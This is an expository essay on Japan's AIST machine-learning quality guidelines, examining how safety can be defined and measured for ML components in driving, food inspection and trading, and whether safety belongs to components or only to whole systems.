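# Safety as a quality of machine-learning components: reducing harmful outputs in driving, food inspection and trading

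## Components, systems and the three layers of quality

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a product that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Examples include the object recogniser in a car, the image classifier that detects plastic fragments on a food line, and the price predictor in an automated trading service. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) publishes the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023; first edition 2020), a voluntary handbook for companies that build products with machine learning. The guideline treats safety as a quality of the component, which is safer when it is less likely to produce outputs that lead to injury or economic loss.

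### Components and systems

Building an ML component takes two programs. A training program uses a dataset to produce a trained model, which is essentially a large table of numbers. An inference program then applies this fixed model to new data from the world to compute an answer. AIST uses "machine learning component" to mean the inference program and the trained model together. The training program usually stays in the laboratory, except in products that keep learning while in use.

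A camera image is usually processed before it reaches a model, so someone has to decide which steps belong to the component. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (Japanese fourth edition, 2023) says that a processing step before or after the model can count as part of the component if it depends on the model's parameters or settings. A step that engineers can define from the problem alone lies outside the component.

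The system is the whole product or service in use, including conventional software, hardware and human operators. In a car, that means the camera, the recogniser, the planning software that controls when to brake, the brakes, and the driver if there is one. The recogniser cannot injure a pedestrian directly. When it misses a pedestrian and outputs that the road is clear, harm follows only if the planning software acts on that output and keeps the car moving. A harmful output is one that can lead to injury or economic loss if the rest of the system acts on it.

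### Why learned behaviour resists a specification

Ordinary software quality management is based on a written specification. Three of the guideline's developers, 小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 (Konishi, Oiwa and Seo, 2022), describe the usual procedure in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて*. People refine the specification stage by stage until every detail is explicit, then test everything in the reverse order, from the smallest details up to the whole.

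Developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write a full specification. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect images, label them and let the training program find the regularities. The data then serve as an implicit specification. AIST explains in its later guideline on generative AI, *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), that the training data implicitly determine what such a model does. But a tester cannot go through an implicit specification line by line. The tester can check whether the component labels ten thousand images correctly, but no document establishes what it will do with the next one.

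The surroundings make this harder. A programmer who writes rules by hand has to analyse the conditions the program will meet, because each condition needs its own branch in the code. With machine learning, developers can skip that analysis unless they deliberately include it, so AIST wants them to do it early. Even a simple application involves many conditions. AIST's example is a sales predictor for a shop, with five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a nearby event or none. AIST counts 700 combinations, which seems to leave out the events (5 × 5 × 7 × 4 = 700); including them gives 1,400. AIST expects a real case to reach about 10,000. A street is harder to analyse than a shop because strangers and nature both affect what happens there. It also keeps changing after the product ships, so a model built from last year's data may no longer match the conditions.

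A programmer can usually trace a conventional bug to a particular line of code and explain the failure, whereas a trained model has an error rate that testing can only estimate. The model may fit its training data closely and do worse on other data, a fault known as overfitting. It may also fail on an unaltered camera image well within the conditions its developers planned for. Suppose a recogniser passes *n* independent tests without a miss. The highest miss rate *p* compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three thousand tests without a miss therefore support a claim of at most about one miss in a thousand, and only if the test images resemble what the car will meet on the road. AIST concludes that a strict guarantee of safe operation at all times is not practical for machine learning.

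AIST's newest guideline, *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), which covers AI that handles text and images together, describes a move from specifications to quality goals. Developers decide from the intended use what quality the product needs, then manage their work towards that goal. They still have to put requirements in writing, but these now cover how well the component must do its job rather than how it must do it.

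### Hazard, risk and functional safety

Safety goals come from an older discipline with its own vocabulary. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. AIST adds economic loss. A spinning blade, a moving car and a shard of glass in a bag of salad are all hazards. Engineers have established methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow or a temperature departed from its intended value. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team examines how each part could fail and what would happen then. According to *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary of revised guidance for industrial plants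 from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), the revision clarifies how studies using these methods relate to evaluating an AI's safety.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Engineers often estimate it as the product of the two, as AIST notes in the generative AI guideline. In finance, risk means uncertainty about gains as well as losses. An oversized trade is a risk in the engineer's sense. AIST also separates risk from quality, which is roughly the degree to which a product meets its requirements. A useless product has poor quality but may be safe, and one that meets every requirement can still cause harm that the requirements didn't cover. This second problem remains when safety is treated as a quality, because safety is then only as good as the requirements set for it.

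Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to what happens. A switch that cuts a machine's power when someone opens the gate provides functional safety, while a fence makes the machine safer without providing it. Under IEC 61508, engineers first define the boundaries of the machine and its controls. They then list the hazardous events, including those that arise from faults and foreseeable misuse, and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. If an event's risk is higher than they can tolerate, they define a safety function, which is an action that brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to that event. They specify what the function must do and how dependably it must do it, and then assign it to particular equipment.

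The IEC's introductory example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Cleaning the blade is hazardous because someone has to lift the cover. The analysis might show that lifting the cover more than 5 millimetres must trigger a brake, and that the blade must stop within a second. Those two requirements describe the safety function. To work out how dependable it must be, suppose that without a brake the machine would injure someone once in ten years, and that the tolerable rate is once in ten thousand years. If the function is rarely needed, its permitted probability of failure on each demand is the tolerable rate divided by the unprotected rate: 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, or one failure in a thousand demands. IEC 61508 has a four-step scale for this dependability, the safety integrity level (SIL), and AIST designed its scale for ML components, the AI safety level (AISL), to correspond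 to it.

A tester can check the brake with a ruler and a stopwatch. An automatic braking function in a car has the same form, "if there is an obstacle ahead, stop", but its condition depends on an object recogniser, and nobody can define "obstacle" as precisely as "5 millimetres". AIST's guideline is meant to address this problem. If a product strongly needs functional safety, AIST wants developers first to apply IEC 61508-1 or an equivalent standard to the whole system. The guideline then supplements or replaces some of the methods for conventional software in Part 3 of the standard.

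### The guideline and its editions

AIST began looking at AI quality around 2015 and set up a committee on it in 2018, according to *AIセーフティーに関する取り組み*, a talk on the institute's safety work (大岩, 2026). Quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies have met almost weekly since. In 2022 the committee had members from twelve companies, the National Institute of Informatics and Tokyo University of Science, and its observers included the economy ministry. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a state agency, paid for the work.

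The motives were partly commercial. 小西 and colleagues argue that a company that cannot show how it controlled the quality of a learned component cannot reassure its customers or, after an accident, show that it took reasonable care. They also thought Japan would struggle to match the United States and China in developing AI but could lead on quality control, a traditional strength. In *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて*, 妹尾 (2025), the researcher who launched the project, wants a standard for how much work is enough, since no business can use AI without taking some risk.

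The guideline is not legally binding. Even the provisions that AIST labels "normative" apply only to those who choose to adopt it, though a customer can write them into a contract. AIST published the first edition in Japanese in June 2020 and the fourth in December 2023. The first three editions are also available in English. As of August 2026, AIST's web page for the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* still listed the fourth English edition as "to be published", so the current edition is available only in Japanese, and the latest that most foreign readers can use is the English third edition from January 2023. Some outdated summaries also remain in circulation. The OECD's *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), an entry in its database of AI initiatives, lists three quality goals and eight criteria, whereas the fourth edition has five goals and fourteen criteria.

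Others have built on the guideline. IBM Japan based a diagnostic service on it in 2021. Two ministries and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency used its structure for their guidance on AI in industrial plants. The need for such guidance was clear. In the agency's English version, one plant owner reports trusting AI only with non-critical facilities and adds that these may not need inspecting at all. AIST also contributed to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, according to the AI Quality Management Initiative, an AIST consortium for companies. This is evidence that practitioners find the scheme usable, but not that it reduces accidents.

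The guideline mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers. It excludes problems for which the developers could not supply the answer, such as building a game-playing program stronger than its makers. Large generative models raised other difficulties, which AIST set out in an annex, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応*, to the fourth edition. The company that builds a product often buys the model from someone else and knows little about its training data, and the model may reproduce parts of those data in its output. The generative AI guideline followed in May 2025 and the multimodal one in March 2026.

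### Three layers of quality

All of these documents use the same quality model, which separates the quality of the product from the quality of its parts. Quality in use is what the whole system delivers to the people it serves or affects. External quality is what the system requires of a component, however it is built. Internal quality is a feature of the data, model, software or maintenance that developers can check to achieve an external quality.

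AIST illustrates the layers with a self-driving car. People expect the car not to collide with obstacles in any conditions in which it can drive, which is a quality in use. This requires the object recogniser to recognise objects correctly in all weathers and at all times of day, which is an external quality and would be one even if programmers had written the recogniser by hand. To achieve it, the developers need an internal quality, complete training conditions, which means that the training data cover the situations the car will meet. This is the quality they can work on directly, by planning which images to collect.

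The wording of the middle requirement differs between editions. In the English third edition, AIST requires correct recognition in "all possible" conditions; in the Japanese fourth edition, it requires this in all the conditions that developers envisage. The difference may only be one of translation, but engineers can use only the second version, because no dataset covers all possible weather, while a team can list the conditions it envisages and check its data against the list. However, the second version doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

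Developers set requirements from the top layer down and gather evidence from the bottom layer up. The weak point is the step from internal to external quality. AIST assumes that developers generally cannot measure an external quality well as a single number, so it has them establish it indirectly by assessing the internal qualities. AIST warns that these terms differ from those in the ISO/IEC 25000 standards for software quality. A team that has made every check therefore has reason to expect few harmful outputs, but only to the extent that evidence shows each check reduces them.

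What the layers apply to can also depend on the product. In the generative AI guideline, AIST applies external and internal quality to the software around a large language model, because most companies buy the model and cannot change how it was trained. In the multimodal guideline, external quality again refers to the ML component, but AIST expects companies that bought the component to rely mainly on the surrounding software to reach the quality goal.

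AIST names five external qualities. The first is safety, which AIST also calls risk avoidance. AI performance means doing the task well on average. Fairness means not treating people or inputs differently on grounds that the requirements rule out. Privacy concerns the personal data that go into a model and may leak from it. AI security means keeping the other four when someone manipulates inputs, data or models. A component may need several of these qualities, and they can conflict. For example, training a model on many dangerous cases may make it better at avoiding harm but less accurate at everything else.

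## What component safety means

In the English third edition of its guideline, AIST defines safety at component level as "a property to reduce possibilities of generating undesirable, probably harmful outputs". It used the same wording in the first English edition, in 2021. To apply this definition, a developer has to decide what several of its words mean.

### The wording of the definition

The phrase "reduce possibilities" in AIST's definition makes safety a matter of degree, so one recogniser can be safer than another while neither is good enough for a car. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets the vocabulary for international safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under that definition a product is either safe or not, and deciding which requires a threshold. In the slides *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン策定と標準化の取り組み*, 大岩 (2021), one of the AIST guideline's developers, describes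 the aim as not making judgements that lead to danger, then restates it in brackets as keeping the probability of such judgements below a set level.

A probability also needs a denominator, and the definition doesn't give one. Suppose a recogniser analyses ten images a second, one image in a hundred contains an obstacle, and the recogniser misses the obstacle in 1% of those. Its miss rate can then be given as 1 in 100 obstacle images, 1 in 10,000 of all images, or 3.6 misses per hour. IEC 61508 uses failures per demand for functions that rarely have to act and failures per hour for those that work continuously. A car's recogniser works continuously, so the hourly figure is closer to what a safety engineer needs. It still has to be interpreted with care, because consecutive images look alike and misses tend to come in runs.

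Calling an output "undesirable" presupposes that someone has decided what it should be. AIST leaves that decision to people at the start of development, even in the hardest cases, such as what a self-driving car should do when some injury is unavoidable. The component must then produce the output they chose as reliably as possible. It can therefore meet its safety requirement and still do something that many people would call wrong.

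Many errors are not "probably harmful". If a recogniser mistakes a van for a lorry, the car still brakes. But AIST has good reason to list mistaking an object's type alongside overlooking the object in its driving example, because a car may not brake if its recogniser mistakes a crouching child for a plastic bag.

The last word, "outputs", limits the property to what the component passes on. If the recogniser reports a pedestrian and the brakes then fail, that failure does not make the recogniser's output unsafe. Whether a component can sensibly be called safe in isolation is a separate dispute. Late outputs are harder to classify. AIST's Japanese fourth edition treats meeting time limits as part of the program's reliability, an internal quality. But for the planning software, reporting a pedestrian a second too late is equivalent to missing the pedestrian, so a developer should probably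 count it as a miss.

### Putting the consequences into the definition

The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has an appendix on the guideline's current, fourth edition, which gives a longer definition. AIST now describes safety as a quality that holds back undesirable judgements by the component and so lowers the risk of injury, economic loss or lost opportunity for the service's provider, its users and third parties. The glossary of the English third edition already lists the same effects and people, but that edition's main definition covers only the component's output. A team working from that definition could end up measuring something different from a team using the fourth edition's.

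The main difference between the two definitions is severity. Suppose that, in every million packs, inspector A misses fifty pieces of soft plastic and one shard of glass, while inspector B misses ten pieces of plastic and five shards. B is much safer if we count harmful outputs, with 15 to A's 51. But if a shard does twenty times as much harm as a piece of plastic, A is safer when we weight the outputs by harm, with a total of 70 to B's 110. The shorter definition allows either calculation, but the longer one requires something like the second because risk combines likelihood with severity.

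Consequences also depend on the product. A recogniser with a given miss rate carries little risk in a warehouse cart that moves at walking pace but a great deal in a car on a motorway. A supplier can state the miss rate and the test conditions, but the customer has to work out the risk, because no single safety rating would hold in every product.

Naming those affected also shows that their interests can conflict. A food-inspection component that rejects more packs protects the people who eat the food but costs the company that makes it money, and both appear in the same list. AIST gives no way to weigh an injury against a sum of money. It grades harm to people and economic harm separately, so neither grading requires that comparison, but the comparison is still unresolved when an adjustment reduces harm to people and increases economic harm.

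### "Safety" or "risk avoidance"

Money is also the reason the property has two names, "safety" and "risk avoidance" (リスク回避性). In the 2021 slides, 大岩 sums it up as roughly safety plus monetary risk, and asks for discussion whether the word "safety" makes people think of losing money. For most readers it probably doesn't. *Safety quality management methods in the development of AI modules* (2024), which presents assessment sheets based on the guideline, specifies in brackets that "AI safety" covers harm to humans and economic loss. AIST has kept both names in its headings, and the fourth edition's definition uses リスク回避性.

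That name also has a drawback. In ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, avoiding a risk means deciding not to start or continue the activity that causes it. A bank, for example, avoids the risks of automated trading by not trading automatically. AIST means that the activity goes ahead and the component makes harm less likely. The glossary of the English third edition uses a better term, saying that improving safety corresponds to "risk reduction". The distinction matters for components that cause no harm because they do nothing useful.

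### Safety and average performance

AI performance, or doing the task well on average, concerns the same errors as safety but weights them differently. AIST attributes the difference between the two to the "different weighting of individual cases". Let *pᵢ* be how often situation *i* occurs and *eᵢ* how often the component errs in it. Average error is the sum of *pᵢeᵢ* over all situations. A measure of safety multiplies each term by a severity *sᵢ*, giving the sum of *pᵢeᵢsᵢ*.

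The weights matter most for rare events. 大岩 considers a situation that occurs once in a million times and that the component must judge correctly. A component that always misjudges this situation but gets everything else right is still 99.9999% accurate. If each such error does a million times as much harm as an ordinary one, these errors add as much to the second sum as failing on every ordinary input would.

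Even a weighted sum lets many small gains outweigh an occasional disaster, although some disasters prevent any further gains. AIST's example in the fourth edition is a demand forecast that leads a shop to order far too much stock. The effects can exceed anything the business planned for, and average profit doesn't show them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose forecast A earns a shop 100 a day but on one day in a thousand causes a loss of 50,000, while forecast B earns 45 every day. A has the better average, at 49.9, but it also has a 31% chance of causing the big loss within a year. A shop that starts with 10,000 in reserve could not survive that loss at any point in the year. AIST wants developers to decide how to balance the two qualities and to write that balance into the requirements.

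In the slides, 大岩 judges performance without considering how bad the worst case is, and safety without considering how good the outputs are, as long as they fall within the safe range. A forecast that is always slightly wrong but never ruinous therefore does well on safety and poorly on performance.

### Safety, fairness and security

AIST uses "fairness" to refer to differences in treatment, and reducing a difference doesn't always reduce harm. For example, a sensor that stops a machine when a worker reaches into it might work 99.9% of the time for tall workers and 99% for short ones. Lowering the rate for tall workers to 99% would remove the difference but injure more people. AIST therefore treats the requirement that protective equipment work for both sexes and every build as a matter of safety, not fairness. It applies the same reasoning to a detector of mechanical defects that is unusually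 good at finding one kind, which nobody should make worse to match the others.

The classification works only if the safety requirement holds for each group separately. If one worker in ten is short, the sensor works 99.81% of the time overall, even though it fails ten times as often for short workers as for tall ones.

Unlike unfairness, harm can occur in a single output, such as a missed hand. Whether a rejected job application is unfair depends on how the component treats comparable people, and 大岩 notes that nobody can check fairness from individual outputs.

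Safety concerns the inputs that ordinary use produces, including unusual ones, while AI security concerns inputs, data or models that someone has tampered with. Suppose a particular pattern of stickers makes a recogniser miss a stop sign, and the pattern would appear by chance on one in a billion signs. The pattern hardly affects the ordinary miss rate, but an attacker who knows it can cause a miss at any chosen sign. In the fourth edition, AIST restricts AI security to risks that arise through the trained model. Conventional IT security covers attacks such as breaking into the developers' computers or sending a malformed file that crashes the image software. AIST gives AI security no scale of its own either. How much of it a component needs depends on how strongly the product needs the other four qualities.

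The line between safety and security is less clear than this suggests, because one of AIST's three examples of a safety failure is an oversized order that follows spoofing, which is a manipulated input. The overlap is probably historical. The first edition, from 2020, had only three external qualities, and in his slides from December 2021 大岩 still counts some kinds of security and resistance to attack as part of risk avoidance. AIST later made security a separate quality but kept the example under safety.

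### Components that avoid one error completely

It is easy to build a component that never makes one particular error. A detector that always reports an obstacle never misses one. A food inspection system that rejects every pack lets no glass through, and a trading system that never places an order cannot place an oversized one. A definition of safety that counts these components as safe seems flawed.

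The answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. If the detector reports an obstacle from the moment someone starts the car, the car never moves, so it is useless but hurts nobody. If the false reports start at motorway speed, the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind may run into it, which shifts the danger from the pedestrian to someone else. If the detector only warns a human driver, the driver will presumably learn to ignore it or switch it off, and the pedestrian is back in danger.

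The trader behaves in the same way. If the service holds only cash and never places an order, its customers lose only the fee. If it already holds shares in a falling market, never placing an order means never selling, and the loss grows. In both driving and trading, doing nothing is harmless only when the system is already in a safe state, or when the constant output takes it to one and keeps it there. A parked car and an account that holds only cash are in safe states, but a car in fast traffic is not, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of parking.

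For the inspector, the amount of harm that moves can be worked out. Let π be the share of packs that contain a foreign object, *m* the share of those that the inspector misses, and *f* the share of good packs it rejects. If a miss costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*_f, the expected harm per pack is

π · *m* · *C*ₘ + (1 − π) · *f* · *C*_f

Suppose one pack in 100,000 contains glass, a miss costs a million yen and a wasted pack costs 200 yen. Accepting everything costs an average of 10 yen per pack. Rejecting everything costs almost 200 yen per pack, about twenty times as much, and the maker bears that cost instead of the person who would have eaten the glass. If a miss costs 100 million yen, accepting everything costs 1,000 yen per pack, so rejecting everything is cheaper. In that case, it makes sense for the factory to stop the line until it has an inspector that works.

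AIST's definition still applies when a change reduces one kind of harmful output but increases another. It covers all harmful outputs, so a false alarm that causes a crash counts against the detector just as a miss does. The always-on detector looks safe only to someone who counts misses and ignores false alarms. This mistake is fairly common because a team that sets out to prevent one kind of accident will naturally measure that kind.

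A harmless but useless component meets this definition, because 大岩 does not consider differences in quality within the safe range. A separate performance requirement excludes such components, for example a car that never leaves the garage. In the fourth edition, AIST points out that risk avoidance, fairness or privacy alone does not achieve the system's purpose. These qualities often take priority over performance because society demands them, so developers may have to accept less performance than the technology allows, but they should not accept less than the business needs. A component must therefore stay within a maximum level of harm and reach a minimum level of usefulness. If no available model does both, the developers have to change the rest of the system or give up the product.

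AIST counts "lost opportunity" as a harm, and its safety scale extends down to minor missed profits, so even a trading component that never places an order is harmful. Taken literally, this makes every mediocre forecast a small safety failure and leaves little that counts only as poor performance. One way to separate safety from performance is to compare the outcome with what people would have had without the component. Customers of a new trading service that never trades have lost nothing they had before, but they have lost something if the service replaced a broker and made no trades while the market fell. AIST doesn't make this distinction, so a team that uses the guideline would have to make it in its own requirements.

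### Two other definitions

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, proposed a definition that requires more than AIST's in one respect and less in another. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of unwanted outcomes that are severe enough to count as harms. Risk applies where the probabilities are known. The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance that more knowledge could reduce. Varshney argues that ordinary training deals only with risk, since it minimises the average loss over a sample. It gives little protection if the sample differs from the conditions of use or contains hardly any examples from a dangerous region of inputs.

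Suppose two recognisers have each passed every test, one on 300 images and the other on 30,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the tests are compatible with miss rates of up to 1% for the first and 0.01% for the second. The true rates may well be identical. If so, the two are equally safe by AIST's wording, and the tests affect only what anyone can claim. By Varshney's definition, the second is safer because less is unknown about it. Varshney's answer is more useful to someone who has to decide today whether to put one of them in a car. AIST comes close to it in practice, because it has developers establish safety through evidence about data and models rather than a single measured rate. The weakness of Varshney's definition is that the most worrying uncertainty, about conditions nobody thought to test, is also the hardest to measure. Its threshold for harm does avoid the problem with lost opportunity,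 because a slightly smaller profit would not normally reach it.

The other definition comes from the international standards for software quality, the ISO/IEC 25000 series (SQuaRE). These standards were not written with learned behaviour in mind. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, noted that AI brings new kinds of requirements, such as fairness and explainability. The 2011 edition of the central standard, ISO/IEC 25010, did not list safety as a product quality, but included "freedom from risk" under quality in use. ISO/IEC 25010:2023 added safety as a product quality, which it defines as the capability, under defined conditions, to avoid states that endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

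The extension for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059:2023, came out a few months before that revision and builds on the 2011 model. It adds qualities such as robustness but has no separate entry for product safety. Its companion on evaluation, ISO/IEC (2024) TS 25058, covers freedom from economic, health and safety, environmental, societal and ethical risk. The ISO scheme therefore treats economic loss mainly as something to assess in the product's use, whereas AIST makes it part of what a system requires of one component. A trading company that looked only at the new product quality in ISO/IEC 25010 would find nothing that clearly covers an oversized order.

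ISO/IEC 25010:2023 also divides safety into five abilities. A product should keep its operation within safe limits, identify events that could lead to unacceptable risk, go to a safe condition when something fails, warn of hazards in time for someone to react, and stay safe when combined with other components. An object recogniser can contribute to some of these, for instance by reporting low confidence in its reading of an image. It cannot put the car into a safe condition by itself, because slowing down depends on the planning software and the brakes.

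## Can a component be safe, or only a system?

AIST treats safety as a quality of an ML component, but a common view in safety engineering is that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. According to *Safety* (2024), a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on building products with machine learning, neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself. If that is right, AIST's checks on data and models measure something other than safety.

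### The argument against component safety

The argument that only a system can be safe has two premises: harm happens only when people use something in a particular setting, and a component's output does not determine that setting. It seems to follow that safety belongs to the system in its setting, and that calling a component safe makes no sense.

Hardly anyone disputes that a trained model must be used in some setting to cause harm, since it can't injure anyone while stored on a disk. According to the textbook, software causes harm either by controlling a machine directly, like a controller that accelerates a vehicle, or by giving people results that they act on, like medical software that suggests an unsafe dose of radiation. The premise that an output's harm depends on how it is used is also plausible. If a recogniser wrongly reports "no obstacle ahead", someone may die if a car at motorway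 speed acts on that output, but the same mistake would waste only a few minutes if an analyst were using the recogniser to sort old video.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson distinguishes reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which means that a system avoids accidents. Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts may interact in a way that nobody foresaw. One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 even though nothing had broken. Its legs unfolded during the descent, which probably triggered the sensors meant to detect contact with the ground. The software treated this signal as a landing, which its requirements did not rule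 out, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

More reliable parts can make a system more dangerous. In an example the textbook borrows from Leveson, thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. If thicker walls halve the number of bursts and each burst does four times as much harm, the expected harm doubles. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure protects people better, even if the walls are thin. The textbook therefore treats a model's accuracy as a matter of reliability, and advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and to design the rest of the product accordingly.

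This disagreement is partly about words, because much of what AIST calls component safety is what the textbook calls reliability. But AIST's longer definition also includes the severity of each error, which depends on the product, so the definition relies on facts from outside the component.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument about general models such as chatbots, focusing mainly on misuse. A phishing email tricks people into visiting a harmful web page, but the email itself is ordinary, with a deadline and a link, and the model never receives the web page. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Someone planning a disinformation campaign could also ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Neither use requires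 bypassing the model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use the outputs, for example in email scanners.

They think their argument also covers many accidents, "though less strongly", but they don't fully analyse those cases. The argument is probably much weaker for a car's object recogniser, because the developers know which vehicle it is for and what the planning software does with its outputs, and no user can give it a new purpose. Automated trading is closer to the phishing case. Someone who spoofs a market places orders they intend to cancel, and each of those orders looks like any other. The intent to cancel makes the order deceptive, and a component that receives only the order data has no information about that intent.

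### Four combinations of output and outcome

If safety belongs only to systems, a component's errors and the harm a system does should each be able to occur without the other. Four cases with the same car show that they can.

| | The car harms nobody | The car harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| **The recogniser meets its specification** | It reports a pedestrian and the car stops in time. | It reports a pedestrian within the half second that its specification allows, but the planning software needs the report sooner and the car stops too late. |
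| **The recogniser is wrong** | It misses a pedestrian, but a separate radar triggers the brakes. | It misses a pedestrian, nothing else triggers the brakes, and the car hits the pedestrian. |

The late report is a small example of the kind of accident Leveson describes. One team allowed the recogniser 0.5 seconds to report, but another designed the planning software for a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. Each part meets its own specification, so testing the recogniser against its specification would not reveal the problem.

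Single cases like these prove that a correct output doesn't guarantee safety and that a wrong one doesn't guarantee harm. They don't prove that the component's error rate is irrelevant. Let *e* be the share of encounters with pedestrians in which the recogniser is wrong, *a* the probability of harm after a wrong output, and *b* the probability of harm after a correct one. The probability of harm per encounter is then

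*e* · *a* + (1 − *e*) · *b*

If *a* and *b* stay the same, lowering *e* reduces harm whenever a wrong output is more likely than a correct one to end in harm (*a* > *b*). The larger the difference between *a* and *b*, the more harm a given reduction in *e* prevents.

Suppose the recogniser is wrong once in a thousand encounters, half of its errors lead to a collision, and one correct output in 100,000 leads to one for some other reason. The car will have about 510 collisions per million encounters, and halving the error rate reduces this to about 260. If a radar prevents 99% of the collisions that the recogniser's errors would cause, the total is about 15 per million, and halving the error rate reduces it only to about 12.5. The same improvement therefore prevents 250 collisions per million encounters without the radar and two or three with it. This is the reasoning behind AIST's rule that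 a component may have a safety level one step lower when an external check covers its errors.

So a supplier who knows only *e* cannot work out how dangerous the car is, and to that extent the objection is right. But a carmaker who knows *a* and *b* has good reason to ask for a lower *e*. The gas tank example shows that these quantities may not be independent, because the thicker walls that reduced the number of bursts also made each one worse. Similarly, a supervising driver whose recogniser misses a pedestrian every week will probably watch the road more closely than one whose recogniser does so once a year, so lowering the recogniser's error rate could make each error more likely to end in a collision.

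### Replies to the argument

AIST can accept that harm needs a setting and that outputs don't determine the setting. It only has to reject the argument's unstated assumption that a part cannot have a property whose importance depends on the whole. For example, being able to hold 500 kilograms is a property of a rope, even though whether the rope is strong enough depends on the load. AIST's scheme treats component safety as an external quality, which is by definition something a system requires of a component. AIST even says that people can evaluate external qualities "only through use".

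AIST also distinguishes the safety of a component from the safety of the whole product. In a diagram of AIST's scheme that Japan AISI reproduces, "safety, risk avoidance" is a quality in use of the product, while "risk avoidance" is a separate external quality of the ML component. Meeting the component's requirement may not be enough to make the product safe. According to AIST's multimodal guideline, the component directly provides only part of the external quality, and the surrounding software has to provide the rest. The component has its own requirement because one company often commissions it from another or buys it as a product, and the contract has to include a requirement that the supplier can test without having the finished car.

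Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies and merged them into 80 groups. Four team members then judged where developers could test each group. They decided that developers could test 44 on the component alone and that 10 applied only to the whole system. One of the 10 is co-existence, which means sharing a computer with other programs without disrupting them. Of the 44, 40 were also system qualities that place requirements on the component, and the other four belonged to the component alone.

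This fits AIST's view that developers can test a quality on the part even though the requirement comes from the whole. The final list of 30 component attributes includes limiting the risk that the component's results pose to health and safety, and has a separate entry for economic risk. However, Lewis and colleagues mention only the health and safety of "system users", which would leave out a pedestrian in front of a car, whereas AIST includes third parties. The evidence is also fairly thin. It consists of the judgements of a small team, whose members at first agreed only moderately, and a survey of 22 practitioners, who disagreed about how important it was to test the two risk attributes. Nobody measured whether testing a component for these attributes reduces accidents.

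ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, offers another reply. A supplier may develop a part before any particular car exists by assuming the conditions of use, deriving safety requirements from those assumptions and building the part to meet them. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. If they don't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter. On this view, an output doesn't determine its setting, but the component still has one because the supplier's documents specify it.

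The method is hard to apply when a component can be used in many ways. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor for cars, a project on which one of them advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one car. A motor that suddenly stops may only slow the car if it drives a whole axle, but may pull the car to one side if it drives a single wheel. The supplier of a recogniser would face even more variation, because cameras sit at different heights on cars and lorries and the planning software differs between makers.

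In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to decide which is which. On this view, a measure can belong in the model even though safety depends on context. The gas tank example supports this view, since thicker walls and a relief valve are both changes to the tank, but only an analysis of the whole installation could show which is better.

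Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less absolute than their title suggests. They see some use in work on models, and they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so the premise about outputs is false. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that consent can't be determined from the information available to a model. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make a model refuse all nude images. This inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails would. A measure inside the model can therefore be justified even when the model lacks the relevant context, if false alarms do little harm.

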